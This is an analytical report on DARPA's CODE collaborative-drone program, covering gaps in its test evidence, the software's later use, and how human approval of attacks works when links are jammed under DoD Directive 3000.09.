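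The group probably completed scripted missions, though this is harder to check. The China Lake flights are mostly evidence for parts of a mission, such as changing formation or navigating without GPS. The 2018 series is better evidence because the aircraft had to combine these abilities against defended targets. The February 2019 flights are the strongest evidence because DARPA directly stated that the aircraft had "successfully" carried out their objectives. That statement is unlikely to be wholly untrue, given how many organizations took part. But "successfully" could mean that the aircraft destroyed every target in all four runs, or that they destroyed most of them and lost two aircraft. The difference would matter greatly to a commander deciding whether to send real aircraft.

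None of the three series provides much evidence that the group would succeed against a real opponent. The jamming and air defenses were simulated, and people working for the same program built the simulation.

In 2016, DARPA said that the Phase 3 aircraft would face an active, unpredictable adversary. Its budget plans for the final demonstration called for several unexpected events and only limited advance knowledge of the group playing the enemy, or *red team*. This would be a much better test than a fixed script because the engineers could not prepare the software for each threat in advance.

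In their accounts of the February flights, DARPA and APL mentioned virtual threats but no red team, so it is unclear how much of this plan was carried out. They did not say whether a person controlled the threats during the runs or how much Raytheon knew beforehand. "Limited" knowledge could mean anything from a rough idea of where the batteries were to a complete list of their tactics. A useful version of the test would have let the red team watch the first run and change its tactics before the second, as a real enemy would.

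### The missing numbers

DARPA, APL, and Scheidt and colleagues have not published a success rate for any of the three series. They also did not report how many runs failed, whether the software crashed, or how often a safety pilot had to take over. Raytheon and its partners may have included some figures in technical papers or reports to the government, but none appear to be public.

Details of failures would be especially informative, because an announcement that the mission succeeded doesn't show the next team what to work on. In four months or more of preparation, an experimental program would normally have aircraft that chased the same target, ignored one or flew into a simulated missile's range. If these mistakes happened mainly when messages arrived late, engineers could work on the messaging. If they happened when two rules conflicted, the problem would be in the planning.

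Even success in all four February 2019 runs would have been weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row. The runs were probably also similar, with the same aircraft, software and test range, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would perform in other conditions than four unrelated missions would be. The earlier series and ground simulations presumably added many more runs, but unfortunately DARPA did not publish a total.

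The published results also lack comparison runs without collaboration, as do those from the Phase 1 simulations. The natural baseline is a group in which each aircraft follows its last programmed mission after losing contact, as drones did before CODE. Suppose the collaborating group destroyed eight of ten targets. CODE would have added little in that mission if the baseline group destroyed seven, but a great deal if it destroyed only two. The testers could have run this comparison many times at little cost with virtual aircraft, and they may have done so without publishing the results.

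Secrecy is probably one reason DARPA hasn't published these results. An opponent could benefit from knowing how long the aircraft can work without GPS, or which air defenses defeat them. But DARPA could have released the share of runs completed, for example, without revealing much about tactics. Fast Lightweight Autonomy, the DARPA program whose small drones flew without GPS, also held no public competitions, but Norton and Yanco published a summary of its results in 2025, about seven years after it ended. CODE's results could still be published in the same way.

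DARPA planned from early on to use detailed modeling and simulation to validate CODE's effectiveness in strike missions. In its 2018 and 2019 budget documents, it scheduled an "independent, fully-informed" modeling and simulation study of the final software for fiscal 2019. "Fully-informed" probably meant that the analysts would have access to the software and test data, which outsiders lack. DARPA still listed the study as a plan in March 2019, after the final flights. It has not published any findings or named the organization that was to do the study, and it is unclear whether anyone completed it.

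## What happened to the software after DARPA

DARPA published no success rates for CODE, but later use of the software is a partial test of Ledé's 2019 claim that it was easy to move between computers and vehicles. DARPA had probably flown it only on Tigersharks by then. General Atomics got it working on a different aircraft in 2020, and Raytheon used it with another type of drone in 2024. By 2026, however, the Air Force and Navy were flying other companies' software, and their accounts of those flights do not mention CODE.

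### The handover to the Navy

CODE went to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops, buys and supports aircraft for the Navy and Marine Corps. NAVAIR took full control of the CODE software database in 2019, according to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*.

In March 2019, DARPA quoted Wierzbanowski as calling CODE "a government-owned system". Government ownership made it easier to supply the software to a competitor of Raytheon, as the government had done with General Atomics by 2020. If Raytheon had owned the software outright, the armed forces might have had to negotiate with it whenever they wanted another company to use CODE.

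NAVAIR had already built a repository of the algorithms engineers tested during the program. In November 2018, DARPA listed this repository and a laboratory environment for testing the algorithms among CODE's achievements. The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division (NAWCAD), part of NAVAIR, set up the laboratory, and Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy there, offered it to the whole Defense Department. If the Army wanted CODE, for example, NAWCAD would provide the software and a development environment with the security arrangements already in place. NAWCAD also had staff with hands-on knowledge of CODE who could help install it elsewhere.

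That help could be as useful as the code. A new team with only a copy of the software would probably have had the same configuration problems as CODE's engineers in Phase 2. But a laboratory like this needs money every year, because computers and security rules keep changing. DARPA requested nothing for CODE in fiscal 2020, and it is unclear how much NAVAIR spent to keep the software usable.

### The Avenger flight of October 2020

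On 28 October 2020, General Atomics flew a government-supplied copy of CODE on its Avenger, a jet-powered drone much larger and faster than the Tigershark. CODE controlled the Avenger's maneuvers for more than two hours "without traditional pilot input", according to the General Atomics company that builds the aircraft (GA-ASI, 2020).

The mission was an air-to-air search, in which aircraft look for other aircraft. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and CODE determined how to pursue them and coordinated the six aircraft, five of which were virtual. The War Zone called the flight semi-autonomous, which is fair because a person chose the goals.

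The two-hour flight was long enough to show that the software ran steadily and that the Avenger could follow its commands. It provides much less evidence about how well the group could search, because GA-ASI did not report how many targets there were, whether the group found them, or whether the test included any jamming. It also provides little evidence about cooperation between real aircraft, because every exchange within the group involved at least one virtual aircraft.

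### What General Atomics had to add

Before flying CODE on the Avenger, General Atomics had to write new behaviors for the air-to-air search and software adapters for use on the ground and in the aircraft.

The new behaviors were necessary because CODE's earlier flights had concentrated on ground targets. A truck moving at 15 meters per second travels 900 meters in a minute, so a drone that has just searched a valley can usually leave it for a while. A jet moving at 250 meters per second travels 15 kilometers a minute and could cross an area the drones have just searched, so they have to keep watching the area's edges or return to it often. They also have to search at different altitudes. General Atomics did not describe its search method.

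The adapters carried the operator's instructions to the group in messages formatted for Link 16, the military data link. The messages travelled over a mesh network of Tactical Targeting Network Technology radios, using the Joint Range Extension Applications Protocol, a set of rules for sending Link 16 messages over other kinds of connection.

The War Zone reported that the instructions traveled over the Link 16 waveform, meaning the radio signal. GA-ASI's wording is more exact and describes only the message format. The difference matters for a program about jamming because resistance to jamming comes mainly from the radio signal. The same message can travel over a link that is easy or hard to jam.

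The Avenger needed an adapter, as CODE's designers had always expected each new type of aircraft would. General Atomics, which was not one of the eight companies in Phase 2, also added new behaviors for a mission that CODE's published tests had not included. This is the best public evidence that CODE met DARPA's goals of extending to other missions and letting outsiders contribute.

It is harder to say whether the move was "easy", because General Atomics did not publish how many engineers worked on it, how many hours they spent or how much code they changed. The flight took place 19 months after Ledé made his claim, but the work may have taken only a small part of that time. General Atomics also changed the aircraft and the mission together, so even the total hours would not separate the work of moving CODE from the work of extending it.

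### Learned pilots in 2022

General Atomics used CODE on the Avenger again in 2022, but this time other software chose the maneuvers. That software was an agent, a program trained through *reinforcement learning*, which means it practiced a task many times and adjusted its behavior to earn a higher score.

| Flight | What chose the maneuvers | CODE's reported role |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | CODE, with behaviors added by General Atomics | Controlling the Avenger and coordinating it with five virtual aircraft |
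| 12 September 2022 | A learned agent | Helping to connect the agent to an infrared sensor |
| 14 December 2022 | Learned agents of three kinds | Helping to connect the agents to the live, virtual and constructive test system |

In September, an agent flew the Avenger for nearly 30 minutes as part of a group of real and simulated aircraft. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Completely Autonomous UAS Flight Using Avenger MQ-20A* describes the agent's behavior as "chase and avoid". Infrared sensors from Lockheed Martin tracked other aircraft, and the agent changed the Avenger's route to avoid adversaries.

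The December flights were more varied. On one mission, a single agent steered the real Avenger around threats. On another, agents flew a real and a virtual Avenger that chased a target together. A third agent used sensor information to choose between courses of action. According to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions Using Artificially Intelligent Pilots*, the sensor tracks were simulated, and operators selected missions for the agents during the flights.

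General Atomics credited CODE and Open Mission Systems (OMS), one of the standards DARPA had named in 2016, with enabling communication between the agents and the other systems. This role was very different from CODE's role in 2020, when it received an objective from the operator and worked out what the aircraft should do. In 2022, another program worked that out, and CODE helped deliver information to it. CODE may also have passed the agents' commands to the autopilot, but the announcements are not that detailed.

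General Atomics most likely kept CODE because it had already connected the software to the Avenger and did not want to build those connections again. The company paid for the 2022 flights from its own research budget, which suggests that it found CODE's interfaces useful but is not evidence that CODE planned well. General Atomics did not publish a comparison of CODE's planner with the learned agents on the same mission, so its choice of the agents does not show that they flew better.

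### Raytheon's use of CODE in 2024

Raytheon also kept working with CODE. In 2024 it brought the software to EDGE24, an Army exercise at Yuma Proving Ground for testing new aviation technology. ASDNews' *RTX Demos Launched Effects Autonomy at EDGE* (2024) traces the autonomy Raytheon used there to the CODE program.

The exercise focused on *launched effects*, small drones that soldiers can release from the ground, a vehicle or another aircraft. Raytheon flew a surrogate for its Coyote Block 3 drone. Collins Aerospace, which like Raytheon is part of RTX, brought a group of drones with a different autonomy system, RapidEdge. Three drones searched for radio signals that might reveal a threat and sent the locations to a command station. The station then tasked other drones to confirm the targets and simulate a strike.

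According to RTX (2024), Collins's aircraft, which flew with RapidEdge, completed their mission even after Collins turned off the command link from the ground. This would be an excellent test for CODE, but RTX did not mention a similar test of Raytheon's aircraft. The exercise does show that CODE could exchange data with another company's autonomy system, which DARPA had wanted from CODE's open architecture, although the two companies shared an owner and could prepare together.

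Raytheon (2025) announced a short-range launched-effect version of the Coyote that "uses collaborative autonomy". The new drone's software is probably based partly on CODE, which Raytheon had used with a Coyote surrogate only months earlier. However, the announcement does not mention CODE, and Raytheon could have rewritten the software or bought some of it elsewhere.

The Coyote's future in the Army was also uncertain. Soldiers tried it in an August 2025 demonstration alongside two competing drones. In February 2026, an Army spokesperson told Janes that the Coyote Block 3 could still join the short-range program if Raytheon corrected "deficiencies". In that comment, the spokesperson did not link the deficiencies to the autonomy software. RTX, the company that finished CODE, has separately agreed to put Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy system on a weapon, Janes reported.

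### Skyborg

Skyborg's core software appears not to have come from CODE, although General Atomics described the Avenger in its 2020 flight as a stand-in for Skyborg. Skyborg was an Air Force program to develop software for drones that could fly alongside crewed fighters. Trimble reports in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) hired Leidos to supply the core software by adapting the autonomy system of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy ship.

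Skyborg tested portability more cleanly than CODE had, because only the aircraft changed between its flights, whereas General Atomics had changed CODE's mission as well. Skyborg's core software first flew on a Kratos UTAP-22 drone in Florida in 2021. Less than two months later, on 24 June, it flew on an Avenger in California for two and a half hours. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Successful Test Flight of Skyborg Autonomy Core System* (2021) reports that both aircraft used the same software release and demonstrated the same capabilities.

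Integration may have taken longer than the gap of less than two months between the flights, since engineers could have prepared both aircraft in advance. Skyborg's early functions were also simpler than CODE's. When two Avengers flew together that October, they exchanged information to coordinate their flight, followed navigation commands and stayed inside set boundaries, according to AFRL's *Skyborg*. Software that performs only these functions needs less information about an aircraft than software that plans a search or an attack, so it should be easier to move to another aircraft.

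CODE probably influenced Skyborg through Ledé, who knew CODE's design and problems well. He became AFRL's autonomy adviser in July 2018 and oversaw all of its autonomy research, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Jean Charles Ledé*. AFRL says Skyborg built on research from across the Defense Department but does not name CODE, and there is no public evidence that Skyborg reused CODE's software.

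Skyborg then became the starting point for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an Air Force program to buy jet drones that accompany crewed fighters. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Wildly Successful' Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*, Brigadier General Dale White said that moving the core software between two companies' aircraft had shown that autonomy was mature enough for the program to go forward. Ledé had wanted people to draw the same lesson from CODE.

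### The government reference architecture

For CCA, the Air Force wrote the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of rules for connecting autonomy software to aircraft. Under A-GRA, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's maker supplies *flight autonomy*, which keeps the aircraft flying safely. Another company can supply *mission autonomy*, which handles tactics. Both have to use the same interface.

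CODE divided the work similarly between its autonomy engine and the autopilot. The main difference is who connects the software to the aircraft. DARPA designed CODE mostly for existing aircraft, so anyone who wanted to use it had to build an adapter, as General Atomics did. CCA manufacturers build the common interface into new aircraft from the start. This limits their design freedom somewhat but leaves much less work for the next autonomy company.

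In 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own software during the same flight. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, an official Air Force page, reports that Hivemind and Collins's Sidekick have each flown prototypes from both General Atomics and Anduril. It also says companies can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months", but gives no integration times to support this.

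These swaps are by far the strongest demonstration of portability in CODE's public record. They do not show that the software performs equally well on every aircraft, since a planner still needs accurate data on speed, turning and sensors. They also did not test the software without contact with the ground. When Sidekick flew the General Atomics aircraft for more than four hours, a person on the ground was sending it commands.

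The Air Force published A-GRA openly in July 2026, together with a second architecture for sensors and other mission equipment. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the second architecture absorbed OMS, an Air Force standard that DARPA had adopted for CODE. OMS therefore survives in a newer form, though it very likely would have survived without CODE.

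### The Navy's flight of December 2025

The Navy, which was responsible for CODE, flew two jet-powered BQM-177A target drones over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California on 11 December 2025. Shield AI led the integration, and its Hivemind software controlled both drones.

NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a mission much like those CODE had flown. A virtual F/A-18 fighter ordered the drones to defend certain patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered. A Navy team leader said it was the first time they had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. The work had taken 16 months.

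This test used two real aircraft working together, while General Atomics' 2020 flight used one and CODE's final demonstration used six. The BQM-177A was also more relevant to a jet-speed mission than the slow Tigershark. NAVAIR reported no jamming, so the flight does not show whether Hivemind would do better than CODE in a denied environment.

The Navy used A-GRA interfaces, which it expects to make autonomy software easier to add to future aircraft. NAVAIR's account does not mention CODE. The Navy already owned CODE and a laboratory to support it, so this would have been an obvious place to use the software if the Navy had kept it up to date. Its choice of Hivemind suggests that CODE was no longer its preferred starting point. The Navy has not said why. Possible reasons include outdated software, a lack of trained staff or a better product from Shield AI.

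### Whether any of CODE survives

The Army exercise in 2024 appears to be the last publicly documented use of CODE. Some of the code was therefore still in use five years after DARPA left, but this does not establish that any of it was flying in 2026. The Navy may still have its repository. NAWCAD was still interested in swarm autonomy, since NAVAIR (2025) reported an award for NAWCAD engineers' work on it, again without mentioning CODE.

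There is weak evidence from 2024 that Sidekick did not descend from CODE, even though Collins and Raytheon both belong to RTX. At that year's Army exercise, Collins brought RapidEdge and Raytheon brought CODE, and RTX presented them as separate solutions. Engineers may have shared ideas or software afterward, but neither company has said so.

Similar functions are weak evidence that later software came from CODE. Any software for a group of drones has to share information, divide tasks and send commands to an autopilot, so engineers who had never seen CODE would still write modules for all three. Contracts, design histories or the code itself could show whether the software came from CODE, but few are public. The Air Force has been particularly secretive about CCA software. Officials said in July 2024 that five companies were working on it but would not name them, according to Air & Space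 Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The Air Force has since confirmed only Collins and Shield AI, so one of the other three could be using parts of CODE without outsiders knowing.

### CODE's assumptions and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supports DARPA's forecast that opponents would fight over the radio spectrum. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Russia and Ukraine are racing to make their drones more autonomous to counter electronic warfare. This is good evidence that armies facing jamming want drones that depend less on their operators. It is weaker evidence for collaboration between drones, because a drone that can guide itself to a target gets much of the benefit on its own. The paper does not report how well groups of drones have worked together in combat, so it cannot show whether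 CODE's methods of sharing tasks would work under real jamming.

Both countries also have diverse drone fleets, which raises a problem that CODE's tests largely avoided by running the same software on every aircraft in a group. In a hypothetical example from CNAS, two attack drones from different manufacturers approach a vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, and jamming prevents a person from deciding which is right. The drones can still communicate, but exchanging labels reveals the conflict without resolving it.

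The drones need a rule for what to do when they disagree, and any rule has drawbacks. Suppose each drone misidentifies a vehicle 10% of the time, independently of the other. If both must identify a vehicle as an enemy before attacking, they will attack 1% of friendly vehicles and spare 19% of enemy vehicles. If one identification is enough, they will attack 19% of friendly vehicles and spare 1% of enemy vehicles. CNAS recommends that the Defense Department explore standards for how autonomous systems behave around each other, in addition to standards for how they communicate. CODE's open architecture, like A-GRA, mainly addressed communication.

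## Which decisions people made before and after the link was lost

On CODE's web page, DARPA said the aircraft would recommend actions to a supervisor, who would approve or disapprove them and direct any changes to the mission. In its announcement about the 2018 flights, DARPA said the aircraft began under a mission commander's supervision and, when communications were degraded or denied, kept to the intent of the mission plan "without live human direction".

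The two descriptions are consistent if the web page covers the time when the commander could reach the aircraft and the announcement covers the time afterward. After losing contact, the commander directed the mission only through earlier instructions. DARPA did not explain how detailed those instructions were or whether they allowed attacks on targets that nobody had seen yet.

### Approving attacks and supervising them

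*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes two public videos about CODE in which the commander has quite different roles. Scharre led the Defense Department group that drafted the department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons.

In a May 2016 video of the interface, a commander directs four groups of two to four aircraft each. The commander draws a box on the map and tells one group to find and destroy all the antiaircraft guns inside it. As the group finds possible targets, the software suggests what each one is, and the commander confirms it. Confirming a target's identity doesn't yet authorize an attack. A few seconds later, the software proposes a strike on a surface-to-air missile system, which it has identified with 90% confidence. The commander looks at a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, which shows a hospital just outside the affected area, and clicks "Yes".

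The commander had ordered an attack on guns, but the proposed target was a missile system. The commander could decide whether to go beyond the order if the link was working, but if it was lost, the software would need a rule for targets that resemble the approved ones or seem more important.

In the other video, a person chooses a surface-to-air missile site as the target before launching two teams. An unexpected, high-priority target appears on the way. One team attacks it without asking permission, while the other continues to the missile site. The commander supervises and could presumably intervene.

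A person is *in the loop* when the software waits for approval before each attack, and *on the loop* when it attacks unless the person stops it. If the link is lost with a person in the loop, the software cannot receive approval and does not attack, so an opponent can protect a target by jamming the link. With a person on the loop, jamming prevents the person from stopping the attack, which goes ahead.

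Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office responsible for CODE, whether a person would have to authorize every target. Tousley said it would depend on the *rules of engagement*, the orders governing when forces may attack, and that these might be looser in an intense war. He also said humans would make the final decision, but he seems to have meant command of the whole mission. He thought DARPA's job was to show what was technically possible, and that military commanders would decide how much of it to use.

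The table below combines these accounts with DARPA's descriptions of CODE's design and flights. It is limited to what public sources support, and the software may have had settings that those sources don't describe.

| Decision | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Mission commander | Aircraft keep the earlier goals; DARPA did not state whether they could drop or reorder them |
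| Assigning tasks | Software, with or without the commander's approval, depending on preset rules | Software |
| Changing routes | Software; the commander can also change what the aircraft are doing | Software |
| Identifying targets | Software suggests an identity and the commander confirms it in the interface video | Presumably software; required confidence not stated |
| Authorizing an attack | Commander in the interface video; software for the pop-up target in the other video | Not stated |
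| Calling off an attack | Presumably the commander; procedure not stated | Not stated |

The record is fairly clear about tasks and routes. It is weakest on attacks, where a mistake would do the most harm.

The table also simplifies the link, which can be slow but still working. Scharre reports that DARPA, in its technical description, told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second to the commander. He estimates that a picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes is clear enough for an untrained person to recognize a military vehicle. A 20-kilobyte picture takes 3.2 seconds to send at 50 kilobits per second, 32 seconds at 5 kilobits per second, and more than five minutes at 0.5 kilobits per second.

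A person could therefore approve individual targets over a very poor link if the targets stayed put long enough. Somebody has to choose when the software stops waiting. DARPA grouped "degraded" and "denied" communications together in its account of the 2018 flights, so it is unclear whether the aircraft stopped consulting the commander while a slow link still worked.

### One commander and the people on the ground

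In 2019, DARPA quoted Wierzbanowski as saying that one operator could command multiple aircraft with CODE. Scheidt and colleagues list roles for the 2017 flights at China Lake that add up to at least seven people for two live aircraft, or at least ten if each Tigershark had its own crew, not counting mechanics and range staff.

These numbers don't contradict Wierzbanowski's claim, which was about how many people give orders to the group. Separating out the jobs that existed because the software was experimental helps in estimating how many people a fielded system would need.

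| Role in 2017 | What the person did | Likely need in a fielded system |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Ran the test and oversaw its safety | None |
| White Force Network operator | Created the simulated jamming and threats | None |
| Tigershark pilot | Helped position the aircraft for each run and keep it safe | Takeoff, landing and faults, unless the aircraft handles these itself |
| Tigershark sensor operator | Helped the crew fly safely and report what was happening | Software would point the sensors, but a person might still check images |
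| Tigershark crew commander | Shared responsibility for safe flight | Might merge with another role |
| CODE operators | Set up the software and checked that it ran properly | Someone would still have to load maps, target data and mission rules |

Scheidt and colleagues call the leader of the Tigershark crew a "Mission Commander", but CODE's mission commander had a different job and a separate station, which reached the aircraft through the radio added for the tests. The paper does not list the person at that station among the staff, so one of the contractor's CODE operators probably filled the role.

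CODE's staff savings would depend mainly on which jobs require more people as aircraft are added. Suppose a fielded group of six aircraft needs a commander, someone to prepare the mission, and one pilot who lands the aircraft in turn. Those three people would replace the 12 pilots and sensor operators traditionally needed to fly six drones. If each aircraft still needs its own safety pilot, instead of sharing one pilot, the total rises to eight. The 2017 flights could not show which figure is closer, because it would not have been sensible to remove the safety pilots from aircraft running experimental software.

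### A pop-up target during a blackout

The hardest decision under this arrangement is whether to attack a target that appears after the commander has lost contact with the aircraft. DARPA reported that CODE's aircraft attacked such targets in simulation in 2018.

DARPA did not describe any individual attack. The commander might have approved the target during a gap in the jamming, or given permission before the blackout to attack any target of a certain type in a certain area. Or the commander might have set only a broad objective, such as clearing a route through the air defenses, and let the software decide what to attack.

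It seems most likely that people approved types of target before the link was lost. DARPA had already designed the interface around preset mission rules, and it expected the aircraft to engage targets under established rules of engagement. The phrase "without live human direction" also makes it less likely that people approved targets while the link was down. But an approved type can be so broad that it hardly differs from an objective. For example, "mobile missile launchers in this valley" leaves the software much less choice than "anything that threatens the group".

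DARPA's 2019 budget document says a single commander authorized attacks on simulated targets, but not whether any were pop-up targets or whether the link was working. The slides by D'Amico and Young list "strike (with human confirmation)" among the behaviors the Johns Hopkins laboratory had demonstrated, and say the laboratory had mostly kept a user on the loop. The slides cover more than 15 years of the laboratory's work on autonomy, so they are only weak evidence about CODE.

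The test is also weak evidence of how the armed forces would have used CODE in war. A simulated missile fired at a simulated launcher can't kill anyone, so engineers could reasonably let the software choose targets to see how well it did. An officer with real missiles could run the same software with a rule requiring approval for each missile fired.

### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Under the directive, an *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

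The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and other unmanned platforms. It required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage a target that an authorized operator had not previously selected. A later amended copy contains the same rule.

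This rule did not ban autonomous weapons. A system designed to choose its own targets during a blackout would not have counted as semi-autonomous, but Scharre explains that developers could still seek approval for it. Senior officials had to review such a system before formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it, unless it was exempt, as certain defensive weapons were.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the lost-communications rule, but its other provisions probably have most of the same effect. Any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption applies. A drone that needs an operator's approval while its link works and chooses its own targets afterward has both modes, so its developers could not avoid the review by citing the operator's approval.

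The 2023 version also requires weapons to complete an attack within limits on time, area and other factors that are consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so has to stop or get further input from an operator, and after a complete loss of contact it can only stop.

Dropping the rule still matters because the 2012 text specified which behavior designers had to prevent when a link failed. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by what its makers intend it to do, and covers lost links only under the general duty to minimize failures. It still lists communications degradation and jamming as possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Human Rights Watch also notes that the department removed "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon but defined an operator as a person, so that change seems to have little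 effect.

Whether a fielded weapon with software like CODE's was autonomous or semi-autonomous would depend largely on what counts as selecting a target. Under the 2023 directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. An order to destroy all the antiaircraft guns in an area marked on a map probably describes a class, because the commander doesn't yet know which guns are there. If the commander later approves each gun as a target, the weapon can still be semi-autonomous. If the aircraft attack whatever guns they find, the weapon is autonomous under the directive, even though the commander chose the area.

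| Instruction to a fielded weapon | Later approval of each target? | Probable category in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these two launchers | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack the launchers in this valley | Yes | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack the launchers in this valley | No | Autonomous |

These categories describe the weapon's design and intended use as well as a single order. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit more than one definition, depending on their operating mode.

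In 2023 the department also added an exemption for autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment, such as incoming missiles. These weapons don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. The exemption would probably not cover attacks by a group like CODE's during a blackout, because an operator who has lost all contact with the group can't stop them.

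None of this establishes whether CODE's flights complied with the directive. The 2023 version did not exist yet, and its senior reviews apply before formal development and before fielding. Its definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments, and the directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. CODE was a research program that simulated its attacks. The 2012 version did apply to weapons development at the time, and DARPA's instructions to developers borrowed its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This shows that DARPA had the policy in mind, but the phrase does not specify who would approve a pop-up target.

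The policy may change again. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the White House ordered the defense secretary, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed every year. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum in June 2026, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline fell by about September. It is unclear whether the department met it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions but noted that people still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

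### Whether approval before launch is enough

Scheidt and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one that can work out an appropriate response to unanticipated circumstances in a very complex world. They expect it to remain subordinate to a human commander, who deploys it, sets its goals and monitors it when feasible. But at some point it has to make and carry out its own plan, without human support, to satisfy the commander's intent.

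Under this definition, the software needs autonomy when something happens that nobody foresaw. The commander can approve the goal and the limits for such events in advance, but not the particular action. If the commander has foreseen an event and approved a response, the software mostly has to recognize the event and follow instructions.

Supporters can reply that military command has always worked this way. A submarine captain may be out of contact for days and still act on an admiral's orders. Few people would conclude that the admiral has lost control of the submarine because the admiral doesn't approve every torpedo. *Commander's intent*, a statement of what an operation should achieve and why, exists so that subordinates can adapt when their orders no longer fit the situation.

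The comparison is only partly convincing. A captain can recognize that an order no longer makes sense, even for a reason the admiral never mentioned, and can refuse an illegal one. Software may follow a rule literally in a situation that would make any officer stop. Tousley told Scharre that people were better than machines at noticing anomalies and reacting to unforeseen events, so they had to stay involved at the mission level. AI has improved enormously since that interview, but an aircraft that recognizes a launcher more reliably than a person may still have no way of detecting that the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire.

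Approving attacks in advance is easier to defend when the approval has strict limits, because less depends on the software's judgment. A commander could allow attacks on only one kind of target, in one area, for 20 minutes, and forbid any attack within 500 meters of a listed building. With those limits, a mission that loses its link can be less dangerous than a badly supervised mission with a perfect link.

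Limits work only if the aircraft can tell when it has reached them. Without GPS, an aircraft may be outside its approved area while its position estimate is inside. If the error could reach 1 kilometer, the software should keep the aircraft at least that far inside the boundary. This shrinks a square of 10 by 10 kilometers to 8 by 8, which leaves 64% of the area, and the safe area keeps shrinking as drift grows. A list of protected buildings also doesn't help if people have moved into a building that isn't on it.

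Approval before launch also gives the commander time to think. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" human control is too vague a standard and proposes "mindful" control, grounded in deliberate and conscious judgment. An officer who spends an hour on the rules for one valley may meet the standard of mindful control better than one who clicks "Yes" on 40 targets in ten minutes.

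The officer can think carefully about whether launchers in the valley are worth attacking as a category, but can't judge a particular launcher that hasn't appeared yet. The officer may also fail to foresee the combined effect of several approved rules.

The most serious argument against relying on advance approval is that circumstances change. Enemy soldiers may surrender, refugees may enter the area, or friendly troops may capture the launcher. The risk depends heavily on how long the approval lasts. Suppose that events that would change the commander's mind occur at random, once every two hours on average. The chance of at least one such event within *t* hours is

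1 − *e*^(−*t*/2).

That is 8% in ten minutes and 39% in an hour. The rate is made up, but it shows why the length of a communications loss matters. DARPA refers only to "extended periods" without specifying how long they are, and an approval that is reasonable for ten minutes may be reckless for an hour.

Like a drone that has lost its link, an artillery shell can't take in new information after it is fired, but it is in the air for perhaps a minute and goes to a place that somebody chose. A drone that searches for an hour has far more time and space in which the original decision can become wrong. Banning all weapons without continuous human control would still be impractical, because the ban would cover ordinary weapons such as artillery. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition of autonomous weapons, those that select and engage targets without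 "contemporaneous human input", covers mundane systems that have existed for decades.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when the software picks the target. If CODE's aircraft destroyed a school bus, the commander might truthfully say that the rule covered only launchers. The developer might truthfully say that the recognition software met its required accuracy, and the person who loaded the target data might truthfully say that headquarters had supplied it.

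The department puts responsibility on the people in command. Under the 2023 directive, anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. According to a summary published with Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, the 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI use in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This makes it clearer whom to question after a mistake, but it does not give the commander the information needed to prevent one.

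That information has to come from testing. Tousley told Scharre that an autonomous swarm could carry out its mission against the wrong target, and that he worried most about whether engineers could test these systems well enough to measure how far to trust them. A commander can decide responsibly when to use the software if testing has shown, for example, that it misidentifies one launcher in 1,000, but would mostly be guessing if told only that the tests were successful.

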